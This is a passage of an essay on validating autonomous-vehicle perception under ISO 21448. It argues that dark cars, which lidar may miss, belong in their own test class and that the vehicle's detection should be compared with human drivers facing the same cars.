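Abbaspour and colleagues describe how engineers applying ISO 21448 divide the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario. A broad class such as "stopped car ahead" can hide the results for dark cars in its average, so the manufacturer has to test those cars separately when "stopped dark car ahead" is a class of its own.

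The objection about endless subdivision is a good reason not to test every combination, but a weak reason not to test dark cars separately. Engineers have a physical reason to expect lidar perception to miss them, black is one of the most common car colours, and a few hundred test approaches would be a reasonable start. A manufacturer can defend averaging results across conditions it has no reason to think differ, but this is much harder to defend when its own engineers have identified one of those conditions as a weakness.

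In the stop-sign example, the detector should be no worse in fog than a competent human driver in the same fog. Applying that standard to paint would mean comparing the vehicle with human drivers approaching the same black cars, by day and by night. This is a more realistic target than requiring the vehicle to detect dark cars as well as white ones. If people also hit dark cars 20 times in 100 million approaches, the vehicle in the example would make nobody worse off, and the case for allowing it on the road would be much stronger. The manufacturer would still have to fix whatever it reasonably could.
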